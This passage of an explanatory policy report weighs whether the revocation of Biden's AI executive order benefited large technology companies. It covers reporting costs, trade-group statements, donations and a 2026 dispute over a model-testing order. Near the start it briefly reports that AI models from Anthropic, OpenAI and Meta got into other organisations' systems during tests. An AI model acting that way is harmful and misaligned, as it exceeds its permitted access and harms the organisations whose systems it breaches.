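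If the clause had been in force, Commerce might have learned about Anthropic's Mythos model while the company was still planning to train it, provided the training passed 10^26 operations. Officials could then have started preparing earlier. But NIST already had an agreement with Anthropic for access before release, so officials had another way to find out, and the clause would not have required them to act on what they learned.

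Under the clause, officials would probably have learned of the 2026 hacking incidents after they happened, but the companies disclosed them publicly anyway. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. The clause would have required companies to report the results of their cyber tests, but it set no rules for running those tests safely.

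Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told IAPP in January 2025 that the revocation would embolden companies to pause their safety measures. He called the result "a live experiment". Its outcome is hard to judge because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done under the old order, and outsiders can't see the confidential answers to the Commerce Department's one survey.

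## Whether large technology companies gained

Weissman's "handout" and the later "gift to Big Tech" are claims about who profited from the revocation. People who use these phrases may mean that large companies ended up better off, that the companies had wanted the revocation, or that Trump gave it to them in return for their support. One of these can be true without the others, because a company can profit from a decision it never asked for, and a president can do what his donors want for reasons unrelated to their support.

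### How much the companies saved

The largest developers gained most directly, because the reporting clause applied only above very high computing thresholds. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department described every company then above those thresholds as "well-resourced". Ending the clause did not reduce the burden on smaller developers, who had nothing to report.

The department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, but it gave no dollar cost. If an hour of engineers' and lawyers' time cost $200, including overheads, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year. That is about 333 hours and $67,000 per company if there were 15 companies, the top of the department's range, or 1,000 hours and $200,000 each if there were five.

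The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a private business lobby, told the department that this estimate was too low. Its members expected to need staff from computing infrastructure, model testing, business forecasting and legal teams. The Chamber gave no figure of its own. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, each of 15 companies would have paid about $670,000 a year, less than the $1.7 million OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024 (Axios, 2025).

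Companies probably minded the prospect of describing unreleased models and their own security to officials more than the hours that reporting would have taken. The Chamber asked the department to keep the reports confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies may also have feared that reporting would lead to licensing. Nobody can put a dollar value on that fear, and the revocation removed the prospect of licensing only briefly, given how the administration controlled access to new models in 2026.

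Large companies may also have gained from the end of the 2023 order's instructions to agencies to promote competition in AI. One trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, had objected to the instruction given to the Federal Trade Commission. A dominant company might well value the end of that instruction more than the saved paperwork. But the commission's powers come from Congress, so it could still bring competition cases.

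### Whether they had asked for it

The biggest technology companies responded politely when Biden signed the order. Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* quoted Microsoft's Brad Smith, who called it "another critical step forward", and Google's Kent Walker, who was confident that Google's existing practices would fit its principles. Amazon promised to help its customers carry out the order. These statements are weak evidence of real enthusiasm, since companies have good reason to be courteous to a sitting president.

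Their trade groups criticized the order more freely. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, was the harshest. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, its vice president Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" that would stifle new competitors. SIIA was "pleased with much" of the order but thought its requirements for private companies did not match the risks. In its *AI EO Timeline* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the faster work on standards, disliked the short deadlines, and warned agencies not to exceed the powers Congress had given them.

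A trade group's statements do not reliably show what each member company wanted. Axios (2023) reported that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to industry groups that had welcomed the order.

The best evidence that big technology companies wanted the revocation is NetChoice's response in January 2025. It "strongly" commended Trump, and its president, Steve DelBianco, said that repealing Biden's "restrictive rules" would keep America dominant in technology. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to comment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*. The Washington Times reported praise from industry, but the two sources it quoted were Gourley, the former defence official, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group.

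Before the election, companies had asked for much less than repeal. In its October 2024 comments, the Chamber asked for clearer instructions and for annual instead of quarterly reports, but it did not ask the department to drop the rule.

Ten days later, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter to the leaders of Congress from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signers wanted a law that would make the AI Safety Institute permanent and fund the testing of models before release. This shows that they did not object to federal testing as such, but the institute's testing was voluntary, and a company can sincerely support voluntary checks without wanting them to be compulsory. Their support therefore doesn't show that they liked the reporting clause. The same applies to the public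 commitments that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made before the order, in which they welcomed outside oversight, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, told the Associated Press in January 2025 that there were parts of the order "that we strongly agree with". Wang, who was in Washington for the inauguration, hoped for lighter regulation and thought the order was too long, but he would not name anything harmful in it.

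So the large companies probably did prefer to have fewer legal duties, but there is little sign that repeal was a priority for them.

### The argument that the order favoured incumbents

The order's fiercest opponents were start-up investors. The best known is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he said the Biden administration was about to create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of the few companies large enough to cope with the administration's rules. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz call start-ups "Little Tech" and contrast them with "Big Tech incumbents".

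Their firm had already written to Biden with its concerns, and the heads of the AI start-ups Replit and Mistral signed the letter. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which had taken large investments from Big Tech, "do not speak for the vast majority" of people who had contributed to the industry, the Portland Press Herald reported.

If Andreessen was right that the order protected Google and Microsoft from smaller rivals, then Trump took that protection away by rescinding it, which would be nearly the opposite of a gift to Big Tech.

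This doesn't fit the reporting clause very well. Hetzner describes the two investors as alarmed that the order would regulate who could operate supercomputers, but it only required owners of such machines to report them. The department expected no significant effect on small companies. A start-up able to pay for a training run above the threshold could also have afforded the reports.

The argument is more convincing as a prediction. Paperwork costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs Google, and the department expected the rule to cover more companies as AI advanced. The department also planned to update the thresholds, which could have kept smaller firms out, but it is unclear whether it would have done so in time.

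Andreessen also makes it harder to say who counts as Big Tech, because he sits on the board of Meta and Public Citizen includes his firm in its totals for Big Tech spending. If the term covers rich technology investors, some of Big Tech clearly wanted the order rescinded. The evidence is much more mixed for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as companies. Weissman's phrase "techbro friends" fits the investors better than it fits those companies.

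### Donations and the campaign promise

Trump's inaugural committee raised a record $239 million, including at least $1 million each from Amazon and Meta and $1 million from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* put the total from technology companies and executives, excluding cryptocurrency, at $35 million, or about 15% of the money raised. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Amazon and Microsoft told Congress they had given far more than the committee reported, so the true share may be a little different.

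Companies with no interest in AI policy also donated to Trump's inauguration. The largest donor was Pilgrim's Pride, a poultry producer, which gave $5 million, according to Entrepreneur's *President Donald Trump Raised a Record $239 Million for His Inauguration* (2025).

Public Citizen has also published much larger figures. When Weissman called Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws a "reward", he cited "at least $1.1 billion" in contributions and lobbying. Claypool (2025), in *Robo-Trump*, broke that sum down for the group:

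| Spending counted | Amount | Difficulty in applying it to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political spending by executives and investors | $764.5 million | Includes Democratic donors and money from 2025; Elon Musk gave 46% |
| Lobbying | $314 million | Covers the first three quarters of 2025, almost all after the revocation |
| Inauguration and White House ballroom | $48.6 million | The ballroom gifts came later |

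The total may be fair evidence about an order signed in December 2025. A better figure for the revocation comes from Minkin (2025), which reported that technology giants spent $61.5 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2024.

Public Citizen's later count in *Big Tech Embraces Trump* covers only money that favoured Trump and Republicans, and comes to $653 million. Of this, $412 million went into the 2024 elections, about 95% of it from Musk and the Yass family, which has invested in TikTok's owner ByteDance. Musk had called for a moratorium on advanced AI in 2023, so it would be odd if he had spent his money mainly to remove a reporting requirement.

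The dates also count against a simple exchange of gifts for the rescission. Trump promised to "cancel" the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, soon after Biden signed it, as Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reported. The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform on 8 July. According to Fortune (2024), the technology companies began to announce their inauguration gifts only in December 2024, after Trump had won the election. Those gifts came too late to have bought the promise. They might have encouraged Trump to keep it, but he had already committed himself in public.

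Campaign donations are harder to dismiss. Andreessen gave more than $5 million to groups backing Trump, by Public Citizen's count. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* recounts that he and Horowitz had met Trump, and that they read out the platform's promise on AI with approval. Trump had made that promise long before they endorsed him, so it seems to have attracted their support. Critics could reasonably object to that as well, because a candidate who offers wealthy people a policy they like can expect them to help pay for his campaign. But AI was only one of their reasons, and Andreessen said that "the final straw" was Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

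The Republican platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and it promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In Iowa, Trump had also talked about censorship. The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out that the order did not restrict free speech, so this was a poor reason to rescind it, but he may still have believed it. He would also have had an ordinary partisan motive to undo his predecessor's work, as he did with dozens of other orders on the same day.

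Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* opens with a list of favours the industry had won, including the order against state AI laws, weaker enforcement and federal contracts. The list leaves out the revocation of Executive Order 14110. Trump also denied that the executives at his inauguration would get favours, saying "They're not going to get anything from me," but his denial is much weaker evidence than that omission.

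### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

Much better evidence of influence comes from sixteen months later. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing, up to 90 days before release. Executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, phoned Trump to object, and that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

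More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. Trump went against part of his base when he sided with the callers, which makes it more likely that the calls mattered.

Even so, the industry was divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the draft. The objectors also won only a delay, because twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which had a shorter review. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, and that it was not immediately clear how much the text had changed.

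The episode makes it easier to believe that Trump would drop an AI safety measure because a few rich men asked him to, but it cannot show that he did so in January 2025. The 2026 calls were about a new proposal and came just before he changed his mind about signing it. The news reports on the revocation describe no such calls, and revoking the order was not a change of mind, because Trump had been promising to do it for more than a year.
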